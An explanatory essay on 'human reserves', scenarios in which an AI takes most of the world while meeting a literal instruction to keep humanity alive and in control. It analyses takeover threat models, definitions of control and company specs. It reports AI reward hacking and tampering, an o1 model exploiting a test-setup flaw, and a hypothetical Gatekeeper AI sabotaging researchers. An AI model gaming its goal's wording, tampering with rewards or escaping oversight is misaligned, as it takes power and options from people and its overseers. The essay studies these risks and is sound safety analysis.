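# Human reserves under AI rule: when people control only part of the world

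## What a human reserve under AI rule would be

A human reserve is a territory, or a set of decisions, that an artificial intelligence leaves to human self-government while it controls everything else. None exists. People who study the risks of AI discuss the idea because an AI could create a reserve while correctly following an instruction that sounds safe. Suppose the makers of a very powerful AI instruct it to keep humanity alive and in control. The AI could settle everyone on one continent, guard the coast, supply food, and take the rest of the planet for its own purposes. People on the continent would hold elections, pass laws and run their own courts, and the AI would never overrule them. This could satisfy the instruction, because humanity would be alive and in control of the continent, and the instruction doesn't specify how much humanity must control.

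### The goal, and how an AI could meet it and still defeat it

An instruction of this kind is an alignment target, meaning a statement of what an AI's makers want it to bring about or respect. Alignment is the work of making the AI's conduct match that target. Juggins notes in *How to specify an alignment target* that the original definition of alignment relied on an AI having fairly clearly defined goals. Current systems acquire their dispositions through training, and it is doubtful that any of them has a single-sentence goal at its core. The one-line goal is therefore a simplification, but a useful one, because the gap is easier to find in a sentence than in a trained disposition.

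A modest target is appealing because people disagree about what a great future would look like, but nearly all of them want to stay alive and keep charge of their own affairs. *Minimum Viable Alignment*, a short forum post, generalizes this idea by suggesting that it might be easier to aim an AI at the whole set of futures that people could live with. One of its examples is a mostly inactive AI that only prevents any superintelligence from forming. But a wider target also includes more futures that people would put up with only because they had lost the chance of anything better.

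Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds human ability in virtually every field. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's position beside such a system with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas themselves. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive power over the world without human consent. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes takeover more narrowly, as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. A reserve seems to involve takeover without disempowerment, because the AI has taken nearly everything but people still run the place where they live. Under the broader definition, a takeover has occurred, since the makers consented to the wording of the instruction but hardly to losing the rest of the planet. That definition leaves open whether people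 in the reserve have lost their power, which is disputed.

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI meets its goal as the programmers wrote it, but in a way that goes against what they intended. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter of his book, gives the example of an AI that is asked to make people smile and does so by manipulating their facial muscles or brain chemistry rather than making them happy. A clever AI would know what the person meant, but its goal is to make people smile, not to do what the person had in mind. Greater intelligence doesn't prevent the problem, because a more intelligent AI has more ways to meet the literal goal.

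*Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), describes a scenario much closer to a reserve. An AI that starts out friendly must, by design, keep at least a billion humans safe and happy while it improves itself. It does this by confining people to a large, zoo-like "happiness factory", where it feeds them, looks after their health and entertains them with virtual reality and recreational drugs. It uses the rest of Earth for other purposes, along with the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach.

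If an AI froze people's faces into smiles or drugged a billion people, something would obviously have gone wrong. A continent where people still have working parliaments is harder to classify. Bostrom defines perverse instantiation as meeting a goal in a way that violates the programmers' intentions, and programmers mostly have intentions about things they have thought of. If they never considered who should have the moons of Jupiter, an AI that takes the moons doesn't violate their intentions. But if every unforeseen way of reaching a goal counted as a violation, so would most of the ingenious solutions that make an AI worth building. A workable test is probably whether the programmers would have switched the AI on if they had been shown the outcome first. Most would presumably refuse if people were left with only one continent. It is less clear that all of them would refuse if people kept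 the whole Earth and nothing beyond it.

### Three cases

Reserves can differ in where the line runs and in what kind of line it is. Three cases cover most of the ground.

| Case | Where people live | What people decide | What the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | On Earth | Everything on Earth except whether to build a rival AI | Everything beyond Earth, and the ban on rivals |
| Continent | In Australia | All public matters inside Australia | The use of every other place |
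| List | Wherever they like | A fixed list of matters | Every matter that the list omits |

From the inside, the Earth case looks most like the present. People stay where they live and mostly lose things they never had. The exception is the ban on rival AIs, which restricts what they can do on Earth. Tegmark's "Gatekeeper" illustrates how such a ban might be enforced. It is a superintelligence whose one goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. It watches for attempts with the least intrusive surveillance it can devise. At first it might only spread ideas that praise human self-determination. If researchers persisted, it would try to discourage them, then distract them, then sabotage their work, and Tegmark allows that it might erase some of their memories. People under such a system govern everything on Earth except the development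 of rival AIs. Tegmark's version is more generous than the Earth case in one respect, since he supposes that people under a Gatekeeper might remain in charge even as life spreads through the cosmos.

If the reserve were a single continent, its boundary would be obvious and people would lose the rest of the world immediately. Australia covers 7,688,287 square kilometres, five percent of the world's land, according to Geoscience Australia's *Australia's size compared*. Eight billion people there would live at about 1,040 per square kilometre, some 300 times the density in January 2024, when the country had just under 27 million people, or 3.5 per square kilometre, according to the Italian Trade Agency's *Country Overview*. Each person would have about 960 square metres, a plot 31 metres on a side. Homes, roads, reservoirs and farmland would all have to fit into those plots, many of them in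 the arid interior. It seems unlikely that so crowded a reserve could feed itself without new technology or regular deliveries from outside, and whoever controlled the deliveries would have power over every government inside, even if they never used it.

In the list case, people can live and travel anywhere, and they vote on listed matters such as schools, marriage law, local taxes and who holds local office. The AI decides everything else, so it holds what constitutional lawyers call residual power, the authority over matters not assigned to anyone. This includes matters nobody foresaw when the list was written, which the AI gets to decide without anyone having to take them away from people.

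None of the three arrangements gives people the final say, meaning the power to change the boundary or the list. An AI could move the boundary without anyone's agreement.

### What the cases take for granted

The cases make several assumptions in the AI's favour. People in them are awake, which rules out Tegmark's happiness factory and any other scheme in which machines tend contented bodies. They are also biological humans, which rules out a possibility raised in the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay on how people might fare after a takeover. A superintelligence willing to spare very few resources for people could turn everyone into software, or even let humanity die out and restart it later from genetic data and internet archives.

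The AI lets people in the reserve change how they live. They may drop a religion or invent one, change their family life, rewrite their constitutions and build new machines, though in the Earth case they may not build rival AIs. In the scenario Tegmark calls "reversion", by contrast, robots strip the world back to early medieval technology and thwart every attempt to record or recreate anything later. The survivors have land and food, but someone else has decided what kind of society they can become.

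The remaining condition, that people really govern inside the boundary, is the most demanding, and two of Tegmark's milder scenarios fail it. In one, a "benevolent dictator" AI divides Earth into sectors for knowledge, art, pleasure, gaming, wilderness, traditional farming and the various religions, and people choose freely among them. Universal rules forbid harming others, making weapons or trying to build a rival superintelligence, and each sector adds local rules to suit its moral code. But the AI set up the sectors, carries out every punishment and limits how many children people have, so its subjects can choose a regime but not run one. In the other, a "protector god" AI raises human happiness only through interventions that preserve people's feeling of being in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. It might arrange a stroke for a dangerous politician or send an inventor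 a useful idea during sleep. In a true reserve, the AI would let a parliament's decision stand even if it had voted for a badly designed dam.

These assumptions make the scenario more favourable than anything one should expect. They rule out drugs, deception and puppet parliaments so that whatever still seems wrong with a reserve must lie in what is outside its boundary, who put the boundary there and who can move it.

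### Earlier versions of the idea

The continent case has a precedent in fiction. In Liu Cixin's novel *Death's End*, published in Chinese in 2010, aliens called the Trisolarans destroy Earth's means of deterrence and order humanity to resettle, chiefly in Australia. They speak through an AI, an android named Sophon. In the account of the plot in SuperSummary's study guide, the Trisolarans say that out of respect for Earth's civilisation they will not exterminate people, and that they will later help them colonise other parts of the solar system. When people do not comply, an alien probe attacks cities on three continents. Billions then arrive in Australia, food and space run short, refugees storm the cities, the Australian government massacres them, and people give up democracy for despotism. A year later a human force working for the Trisolarans kills the people still outside Australia and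 bombs every source of electricity on the continent. Sophon announces that people must now live on limited food, suggests that they eat one another, and expects only a small fraction of them to be left when the Trisolaran fleet lands.

The novel has an alien ruler and a worse reserve than the continent case, which assumes that the AI feeds people and leaves their governments alone. But the sequence still applies to the AI case. The terms Sophon first announced were harsh but survivable, and they got much worse once everyone was inside and could do nothing about them.

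Tegmark's book describes the opposite, a reserve that people make for themselves. It is part of his "libertarian utopia", in which many superintelligent AIs compete and cooperate, and the only rule is the protection of private property. The AIs own enormous machine zones full of factories and computers. In mixed zones, people live among robots, cyborgs and uploaded minds. Groups of people created the human-only zones early on by banding together to forbid the sale of land there to non-humans. Inside these zones, people ban technologically enhanced organisms and machines at least as intelligent as humans, and life goes on much as it does today, with less poverty and disease. Their economy has so little to do with the machines' that the large gap in wealth hardly affects them.

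Tegmark doubts that this would last, and his reasons apply to any reserve whose people are free to bargain with outsiders. Persuasive AIs could induce the residents to campaign for allowing land sales. Even a determined opponent of technology might sell a field to save a sick child. Falling birth rates could also shrink the reserve without any pressure from AIs. In each case, the reserve would shrink even though its residents still governed themselves.

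His "zookeeper" AI leaves people much less. It keeps some humans as curiosities, as people keep pandas, and gives them bodily care, safety and enough variety to make them interesting to watch. In *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a brief summary of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, Conn (2017) writes that these humans "feel treated like zoo animals and lament their fate". People in a reserve may well not feel this way, which is one reason their unhappiness cannot be the test of whether something has gone wrong.

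People debating AI risk online often compare humans to animals. One commenter imagined that Earth could become one huge nature reserve, which would be to humans what present reserves are to mice. Another compared humans to mice living where somebody wants to build a chip factory, with nowhere else to go. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful. It forecasts that humanity probably survives, given AIs that care about it at least slightly, and lives as well as a tiny share of resources permits, while the AIs take almost everything else. The essay estimates that the reachable universe contains about 4 billion galaxies. With a sliver of that, people could live in comfort for a very long time, but they could never grow to match the strongest AIs, and in the far future their resources would run out sooner than a larger share would.

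In that essay, "humanity" covers every mind that descends from modern human civilisation, so it might include few or no biological people and need not occupy a separate place. One argument in the essay is that people in such a world could still make their own decisions. Human beings obey the laws of physics in every detail, and few would say that physics coerces them. Likewise, a superintelligence could arrange a world in which its weaker inhabitants' choices were still their own. The comparison works only up to a point, because physics has no purposes and its laws don't change when people do something inconvenient, whereas an AI that controls a reserve's boundary could change its rules for that reason.

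## How a reserve can meet the words "alive and in control"

The instruction to keep humanity alive and in control does not state who is in control, over what, at what level of decision, for how long, or against whose opposition. An AI given only this instruction must settle all five questions before it can act, and it can arrive at a reserve by choosing the least demanding answer to each.

Humanity is eight billion people with no common government, so a reserve could put humans in control without giving most of them a say. In the continent case, the AI might leave Australia's affairs to its existing parliament and voters. Humans would then govern the continent, although nearly everyone living there would have no vote. People can also control small decisions without controlling large ones. A council might set bus timetables while somebody else decides whether to flood the town for a reservoir.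 "Keep" suggests something lasting, but an AI could keep people in control of Australia for a century and then take it back for the iron ore. The easiest gap to miss is whether control has to withstand opposition. A shopkeeper controls her shop partly because nobody with an army wants it, and people in a reserve control their territory in much the same way. If control has to hold up against the AI itself, no reserve provides any.

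Humanity could also count as "alive" if only a few thousand people survived, since that would be enough to keep the species going, but the three running cases assume that everyone survives.

### Some domain or every domain

The question of what people control is the one that produces the reserve, and a little logic makes it easier to see. Let a domain be any territory or class of decisions, and let C(d) mean that humans control domain d. "Humanity is in control" then has two extreme readings:

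- ∃d C(d): there is some domain that humans control.
- ∀d C(d): humans control every domain.

Both readings are possible in English because speakers can leave out "some" and "all". "She has read Tolstoy" can mean one novel or all of his works, and listeners work out which from context.

Every reserve satisfies the some-domain reading, and so does a prison where the inmates run the library. No society has ever satisfied the every-domain reading, because nobody controls earthquakes. People interpreting a request normally assume that the speaker isn't asking for the impossible. An AI that makes this assumption about its makers will reject the every-domain reading, and if it considers only the two extremes, it is left with the some-domain reading. Interpreting the request charitably therefore doesn't protect against a reserve in this case, and may even lead to one.

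People must mean something in between, of the form ∀d (d ∈ S → C(d)), meaning that humans control every domain in some set S. The claim then depends on S. If S is Australia and its affairs, the formula describes the continent case. If S is everything on Earth except the building of rival AIs, it describes the Earth case. If S is a fixed list of matters, it describes the list case.

One could try to define S without listing its members, for instance as every domain that anyone controls. This would not require humans to do the impossible, since no one controls earthquakes, and it would exclude the Earth case, since the AI controls Jupiter. But it would also stop people from ever letting an AI run something on its own account, even if they wanted to. One could instead define S as whatever humans controlled on the day they gave the instruction. Whether a case passes would then depend on the baseline,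 the state of affairs against which one measures a loss, and the Earth case would nearly pass.

### Control as setting and getting goals

A definition of control might help to choose S. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) propose one, because they found that even authors who discuss loss of control at length seldom say what people would be losing. They define control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants and that isn't a foregone conclusion. People who want the sun to rise tomorrow don't count as controlling it, because it will rise whatever they do.

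Whoever sets the goals may be a person, a company or a whole species, and needs some system for achieving them. Chin and colleagues list four requirements:

- The goal-setter must be able to set goals continually, and to re-set them when circumstances change.
- The system must have a working control loop, in which it senses conditions, decides what to do and intervenes, over and over.
- The system must have requisite variety, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term for enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs it. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter but not with a blizzard lacks it.
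- The goals of any subsystems must fit those of the whole. A delivery company needs drivers who try to arrive on time.

Control in this sense depends on who holds it and at what level. A delivery company controls whether parcels arrive, while its driver controls how to drive the truck. For Chin and colleagues, someone is in control of a goal if they have a system available that can reliably achieve it. A person can be in control of one goal but not another, even if one is a step toward the other. Chin and colleagues also deny that anyone ever has absolute control, since no goal is certain, no control loop is flawless and no system can counter every disturbance.

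Chin and colleagues allow an unqualified sense of being in control, which would be risky to give an AI. In this sense, people are in control, without mention of any particular goal, if they set only plausible goals and have systems that can reliably reach them. What counts as plausible depends on the context. For most of history a Moon landing was not a plausible goal, so people who stayed on the ground had not lost control of anything. By the same reasoning, people in Australia who no longer hope to see Africa are in control, because they have no unattainable goals left. Chin and colleagues partly answer this with the idea of goal shift, the gradual change of someone's objectives over time, which they treat as a failure when worse goals displace productive ones. Giving up the other continents because an AI guards the coast looks like such a failure. But somebody has to judge that the new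 goals are worse, and the people who hold them may disagree.

The three cases differ once one puts actual goals into f. In the Earth case, people keep a working control loop for nearly everything they manage now. Chin and colleagues give the ozone layer as an example of such a loop at the scale of humanity. People detected that certain industrial gases, the CFCs, were thinning the layer, decided to ban them and carried out the ban, and the layer has gradually recovered. People could still do all of that. They would lose the ability to set goals about space and about rival AIs, which fits what the paper calls a partial loss. Its example is a government deadlocked on one vote, which can still govern in every other area unless the blocked matter is critical. Space may well be critical, because people who can't leave Earth couldn't deflect an asteroid. The AI could also dim the Sun by building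 around it, in which case sunrise would no longer be a foregone conclusion, but people still wouldn't control it.

In the continent case, people can't complete the last step of the ozone loop. They could measure the thinning over Australia and ban CFCs at home, but they could do nothing about factories that the AI ran in Asia. If the AI's food deliveries are certain, people will have enough to eat whatever they do, so they don't control the outcome. If the deliveries are uncertain, people depend on a subsystem whose goals they can't set. Crowding everyone onto one continent also reduces variety. Chin and colleagues argue that civilisation is resilient because it has many peoples and institutions that fail for unrelated reasons, and on a single continent one drought or crop disease could reach everybody.

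People in the list case are in the truck driver's position. They decide how schools teach and who sits on the council, but the AI sets the overall direction. The paper ranks goals from operational to tactical to strategic, with ideals at the top, and a generous list could cover the lower two levels thoroughly and leave out the upper two. Goals also move between levels. Finding food is usually routine but becomes strategic in a crisis. People who can't add to the list can't change their goals when something outside it becomes important, so they fall short of the first requirement even if the AI honours every item.

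The goals discussed so far belong to people inside a reserve. Chin and colleagues treat humanity as a whole separately, because it has no seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. They write that control at that scale is best understood as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine "what future it inhabits". The continent and list cases fail this test, since the AI decides most of what happens in the world. The Earth case depends on how much weight to put on "inhabits", because people would still shape the future of the only planet they lived on. But in the same passage, Chin and colleagues describe an extreme loss of control as one that irreversibly closes off the options within which humanity could realise its highest ideals, and an AI that takes everything beyond Earth closes off many options.

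Humanity may already fail a test this demanding. According to the same paper, humanity's highest goals emerge from the way billions of people argue, persuade and imitate one another. No parliament chooses them, and recommendation algorithms already influence which ideas spread. An AI could reasonably conclude that humanity never had control in the demanding sense, so there is none to preserve when the AI is told to *keep* humanity in control. It would then fall back on a weaker sense of control, which a reserve can meet.

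### Control over outcomes and control over AI

Most people who write about losing control to AI mean something else by it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use and found that they generally describe humans losing the ability to manage, direct or intervene in the operation of AI systems. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, describes AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues find that the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also implies that there is no clear path back. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), that report distinguishes two ways of losing control.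 In a passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems, out of trust or competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In an active one, the AI systems evade or oppose oversight.

Chin and colleagues deliberately don't require humans to control AI systems, only to retain control of the things they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. People in the Earth case have that kind of control over almost everything on Earth. But they have lost control over AI, because they can't direct the AI that holds the rest of the universe and have no way to regain control of it. People in the continent and list cases have also lost control over AI, however well it behaves. So an instruction to keep humans in control of AI systems would exclude all three cases if it covers every AI system. If it covers only some, a reserve might satisfy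 it, because people there might fully control the software in their own hospitals.

Control over AI also leaves a gap, because it does not specify who holds the control. Suppose a company keeps perfect command of its AI and orders it to move everyone else to Australia. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as the developer's inability to reliably predict or steer the system, and this company can do both. Requiring control over AI therefore rules out reserves that an AI creates against its makers' wishes, but not reserves that some people create for others.

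Uuk and colleagues borrow a classification of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows direct orders. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to them. Under intention-based control, it works out what people want and does that. Under delegated control, it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for orders. In the continent case, an AI that moves everyone to Australia because its makers told it to keep humanity in control, without saying of what, may be under explicit control the entire time. But Uuk and colleagues count a failure of implicit or intention-based control as loss of control, and by that measure the makers lost control as soon as the AI settled on the reading that was easiest to satisfy.

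Some descriptions of loss of control don't cover the Earth case, probably because they weren't written with it in mind. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes loss of control as a scenario in which rogue AIs dominate the planet and people have either died or lost their influence. He calls an AI rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. An AI that takes everything except the planet doesn't obviously dominate it, apart from enforcing the ban on rivals. Carlsmith adds that rogue AIs might control only some fraction of civilisation, which he wouldn't call a full loss of control. In the Earth case, the AI controls almost nothing of civilisation as it now exists but almost all of the cosmic endowment, so the fraction is close to zero or close to one depending on which of the two it is measured against. Carlsmith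 also excludes voluntary transfers of power, so he wouldn't call it a loss of control if people freely signed away everything beyond Earth, though he allows that this could still be bad.

The Earth case also fits poorly on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. They grade events by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop), using economic impact as a proxy for both. A "deviation" is low on both, "bounded" loss of control is severe but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. Losing the galaxies might do people no harm this century, but it could never be reversed, and no grade covers a permanent event that does little immediate damage. They also leave human disempowerment out of their scope because its nature is uncertain.

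### What companies' published targets ask for

No company has published a target that reads "keep humanity alive and in control". The closest equivalents are AI companies' documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says humanity should be "in control of how AI is used" and of how AI behavior is shaped. OpenAI lists this principle among its red lines, the high-level commitments that apply to every deployment of its models. It also promises not to allow uses of its models that undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes.

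This principle does specify what people are to control, namely AI, which on the plain reading excludes all three reserves. It does not specify whether humanity must control every use of every AI, for how long, or which humans act for humanity. It is also mainly a promise about OpenAI's own conduct. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec contains public commitments that go beyond measurable model behaviour to training intent and limits on deployment, and gives one of the red-line principles as an example. The principle appears in the Spec's overview, which OpenAI wrote primarily for human readers, before the direct instructions to the model.

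Those instructions come closer to settling the scope. OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions in a chain of command, with its own fixed rules at the top, followed by its system messages, then developers, then users. Subject to the fixed rules, the document "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to the levels below. This gives the residual power to the company and its customers, whereas in the list case the AI keeps it. But the chain of command only divides up authority over what an assistant does in a conversation or a task, not over territory, resources or the future. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the most recently announced revision, on August 18, 2026, mention new guidance on teenagers, false premises and the limits of the model's abilities, along with small edits, but no change to the principle on human control.

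Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses different wording. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026), the company's constitution requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity, where earlier versions offered softer guidelines. *Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's "final authority" on what it wants Claude to be, and the company aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it.

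The phrase that Semafor quotes, a prohibition on disempowering people, has the same gap, though it seems harder to get around than a duty to keep them in control. If any loss of power counts, an AI that takes over a company's bookkeeping has disempowered somebody, and nobody reads the rule that way. If only a total loss counts, an AI that leaves people a continent has complied. Here too, an interpreter who rejects the first reading as absurd can end up with the second, which permits a reserve, unless something else in the text or the training sets a scope between the two.

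### Whether a capable AI would know what was meant

An obvious objection is that an AI able to run a planet would almost certainly understand that people who ask to stay in control don't mean control of Australia alone, especially if it had learned from a vast amount of human writing. Bostrom replies that such an AI would know what people meant and pursue the literal goal anyway. This assumes that its makers gave it a literal goal, which companies now try to avoid. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an instruction loses its force if it conflicts with "either the letter or the implied intent" of a higher-ranking one. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files, and classes this as a case of misaligned goals. In Yampolskiy's terms, OpenAI is aiming for intention-based control.

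Aiming for it doesn't ensure that the trained system has it. A model can describe accurately what its makers want and act on something else, as a tax lawyer can explain the purpose of a law that she is helping a client avoid. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the ideals in its constitution. There is some experimental evidence of the problem on a small scale. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies covering eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by gaming the measure of success without doing what the measure was for. Two independent studies found reward hacking, and in the evidence reviewed it spread from simple gaming to tampering with the reward itself and persisted despite standard countermeasures. Uuk and colleagues rated it only "weakly plausible" because it was rare and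 nobody had confirmed that it arises under natural conditions. The systems date from mid-2025 or earlier, so this is weak evidence for or against the problem in current models.

Even if the training works and the AI cares about what its makers meant, it can follow their intentions only if they had some. Carlsmith discusses a company whose written rules imply some behaviour in a situation the writers never considered. He says it can be hard to tell what they intended, just as it is hard to tell what the American founders intended for a technology they never imagined. He proposes that it is often enough to prevent flagrant cases, meaning behaviour the designers would have strongly rejected after a little reflection. By that test the continent case is flagrant, but designers might well disagree about the Earth case. Carlsmith expects borderline cases usually to have lower stakes, but he allows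 that a few could matter enormously. For those, he thinks people must either decide in advance what they want or build AIs that can reflect on the question as people would have done. The Earth case looks like one of the few, since what happens to the whole universe beyond Earth depends on a point the makers may never have discussed.

The wider public wouldn't agree on an answer either. In the internet forum discussion *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, the person who started the thread suspects that any human control alongside a superintelligence would be an illusion, because the AI could predict and arrange every choice. One participant replies that an AI could want people to have as much real control as possible and carry out their wishes without manipulating them. Another would rather have a well-meaning AI make the "big-picture decisions" than flawed human officials, and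 might happily accept the list case. Chin and colleagues report that ideas in favour of letting AIs succeed humanity have been gaining momentum. A forum thread isn't a survey, but an AI that looked to the public for the intended scope of "in control" would find answers ranging from nothing to everything.

The AI would then have to choose for itself. Yampolskiy describes a trade-off in which a system with more freedom to interpret requests carries out fewer harmful or foolish orders, but people have less control over how it behaves. The AI's best response is probably to ask. OpenAI wants its models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, and to default to inaction when two of OpenAI's fixed rules conflict. An AI that treated the scope of human control the same way would change nothing until people answered, so no reserve would come about. But an AI with its own uses for the rest of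 the planet would have a reason not to ask.

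## Whether an AI would leave people a reserve, and on what terms

An AI might leave people a reserve because its target requires living, self-governing people, or for reasons of its own. The motive affects how many resources the AI would spend on keeping the reserve going and whether the people inside would really govern it.

If the AI's target is to maintain a reserve for people, it would give up almost anything else to defend that reserve. It would also have to leave the parliament alone, because the target includes people's control of the reserve as well as their survival. Even an AI whose only goal was to keep Australia alive and self-governing would have a reason to take the other continents, since more factories and more energy would let it guard Australia against more dangers and for longer.

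An AI that seized power for goals unrelated to people would spare them only if that served its goals, or if it cared about them a little and keeping them alive took few resources. It would have no particular reason to let them govern themselves, and might keep them in shelters, in a zoo or as stored brain scans. Most of the published argument is about this kind of AI, and mainly about whether people would survive. A reserve requires both survival and self-government, so it can't be more likely than survival and is probably much less likely.

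In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, considers the example of horses. Engines have replaced them, but plenty of horses remain because some people like having them around. Soares accepts that an AI would keep people if it enjoyed their company more than whatever it could build by taking them apart. He thinks nobody knows how to make an AI care about people in that way.

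### The sunlight argument

Some people expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a book with Soares on the danger, answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He imagines an AI that builds a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures all its light. To keep Earth lit, the AI would have to leave a hole. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and orbits about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres from the Sun, so the share of the Sun's output that reaches it is

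π(6.4 × 10⁶)² / 4π(1.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had $170 billion at the time. The same share of that fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. An AI that didn't care whether Earth stayed lit would be in the same position. The hole would cost it very little, but it would get nothing in return.

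People could secure sunlight through trade only if they turned it into something the AI valued more than whatever it could make from the same light. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country wants 30 of both and works alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45. But this arithmetic assumes that the Sylvanians go on existing, and it doesn't compare trading with Sylvania to taking its land. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their owners sent many of them to glue factories because their work was worth less than the hay they ate.

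The argument also depends on the AI wanting all the sunlight, and some AIs might be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that companies would keep building AIs until they had one that wanted more. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, its makers would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a security test of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. The server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model used a flaw in the test's setup to start a new copy of the server and have it print the answer. He thinks training on hard problems produces this kind of persistence. One model's behavior in one test is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do with the Sun, but companies do have a commercial reason to want persistent models.

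Yudkowsky says the analogy shows only that Earth's safety doesn't follow from the size of the solar system. It leaves open whether an AI would have a motive to spare people. If it did, he adds, the solar system wouldn't need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts. The sunlight reaching Earth is more than 200,000 times that. If the Sun's output were scaled to Arnault's fortune, the power those bodies need would be worth about a thirtieth of a cent.

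People also need food, and crops waste most of the light that falls on them. But even if crops turned only one percent of that light into food, about a two-thousandth of Earth's sunlight would feed everyone. Needing so little makes people more likely to survive, but not more likely to keep the planet. An AI that cared slightly about living people, and not at all about where they lived, could light enough greenhouses to feed them and let the rest of the Earth go dark.

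### Whether an AI would care a little

In a 2023 online exchange, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued to Soares that an AI might well have a small motive to spare people. He measured kindness by the share of its resources an agent would devote to helping existing weak agents get what they want. Soares called this pseudokindness because he thought the ordinary word had too many other associations.

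Christiano reasons from humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. He thinks people would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. They kill cows for other ends, but they also care a little about what actual cows want. Anyone confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth must therefore think it would be at least a million times less kind than people. Christiano finds that confidence hard to justify, because a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and training would do little to remove a preference that takes almost no resources to satisfy.

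One objection is that people single out kindness, and expect it in other minds, only because they happen to be kind themselves. Christiano agrees that this would be a mistake about art, since people would ask whether AIs like art only because people do. But he argues that any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will spare it, whatever that species is like. Another objection is that human kindness arose from accidents, such as the need to trade favours with neighbours. Christiano replies that if many separate accidents can produce kindness, it is probably not rare. Companies also train AI systems to imitate people and reward them for treating people well, which might make them kind too.

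Christiano found one objection more compelling, that continued training could eventually remove an AI's kindness. Evolution shaped people's motives before they were very clever, whereas companies keep training their systems as the systems become more intelligent. He thinks training would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in the training tasks.

Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences in exactly the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that it would do so in the right way. An AI might satisfy people by granting wishes, and only the most careful would wish for things that left them alive and well. It isn't obvious that an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. The AI might also find that it could get something it liked better from almost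 the same resources. He guessed that people who met a young alien species would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than fulfil its desires, so he doubted that even people are pseudokind in the strict sense.

Christiano thought this made kindness sound harder than it is. Ordinary people who want to help someone ask what that person wants, and if the help is unwelcome they try something else. In practice, he said, respecting preferences often involves respecting autonomy and self-determination. He asked Soares to imagine a weak species discussing whether approaching humans will murder them all. It would be strange for them to conclude that human help must be as bad as murder.

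This disagreement matters more for a reserve than how much the AI cares, because only some kinds of caring lead to one. An AI that respected autonomy would probably leave people to govern themselves somewhere, but one that granted wishes or tried to improve people probably wouldn't. During the exchange, Soares shifted a little towards thinking that an AI might keep people and distort them rather than kill them. He also mentioned that an AI might confine people and then give them more power than they had the wisdom to use. That would be a reserve of a sort, though its people might destroy it themselves.

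Oliver Habryka, who joined the exchange, expected a mind's concept of kindness to change as it reflected. A very intelligent AI might see no reason to favour the people who happened to exist when it took power, and prefer to be kind to some idealised being that resembled them. Christiano answered that few people reason so impartially, and that he didn't expect people to give up 99 percent of their kindness to existing creatures if they thought for longer. If Habryka is right, an AI might sincerely set up a reserve and abolish it a thousand years later because its concept of kindness had changed.

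Yudkowsky and Soares return to the subject in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they answer the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters." They argue that niceness isn't a single scale, so an AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice. It can behave well for many reasons, most of which wouldn't lead it to set resources aside for people later. If they are right, the good behavior of current chatbots is weak evidence for Christiano's view, though it is hardly evidence against it.

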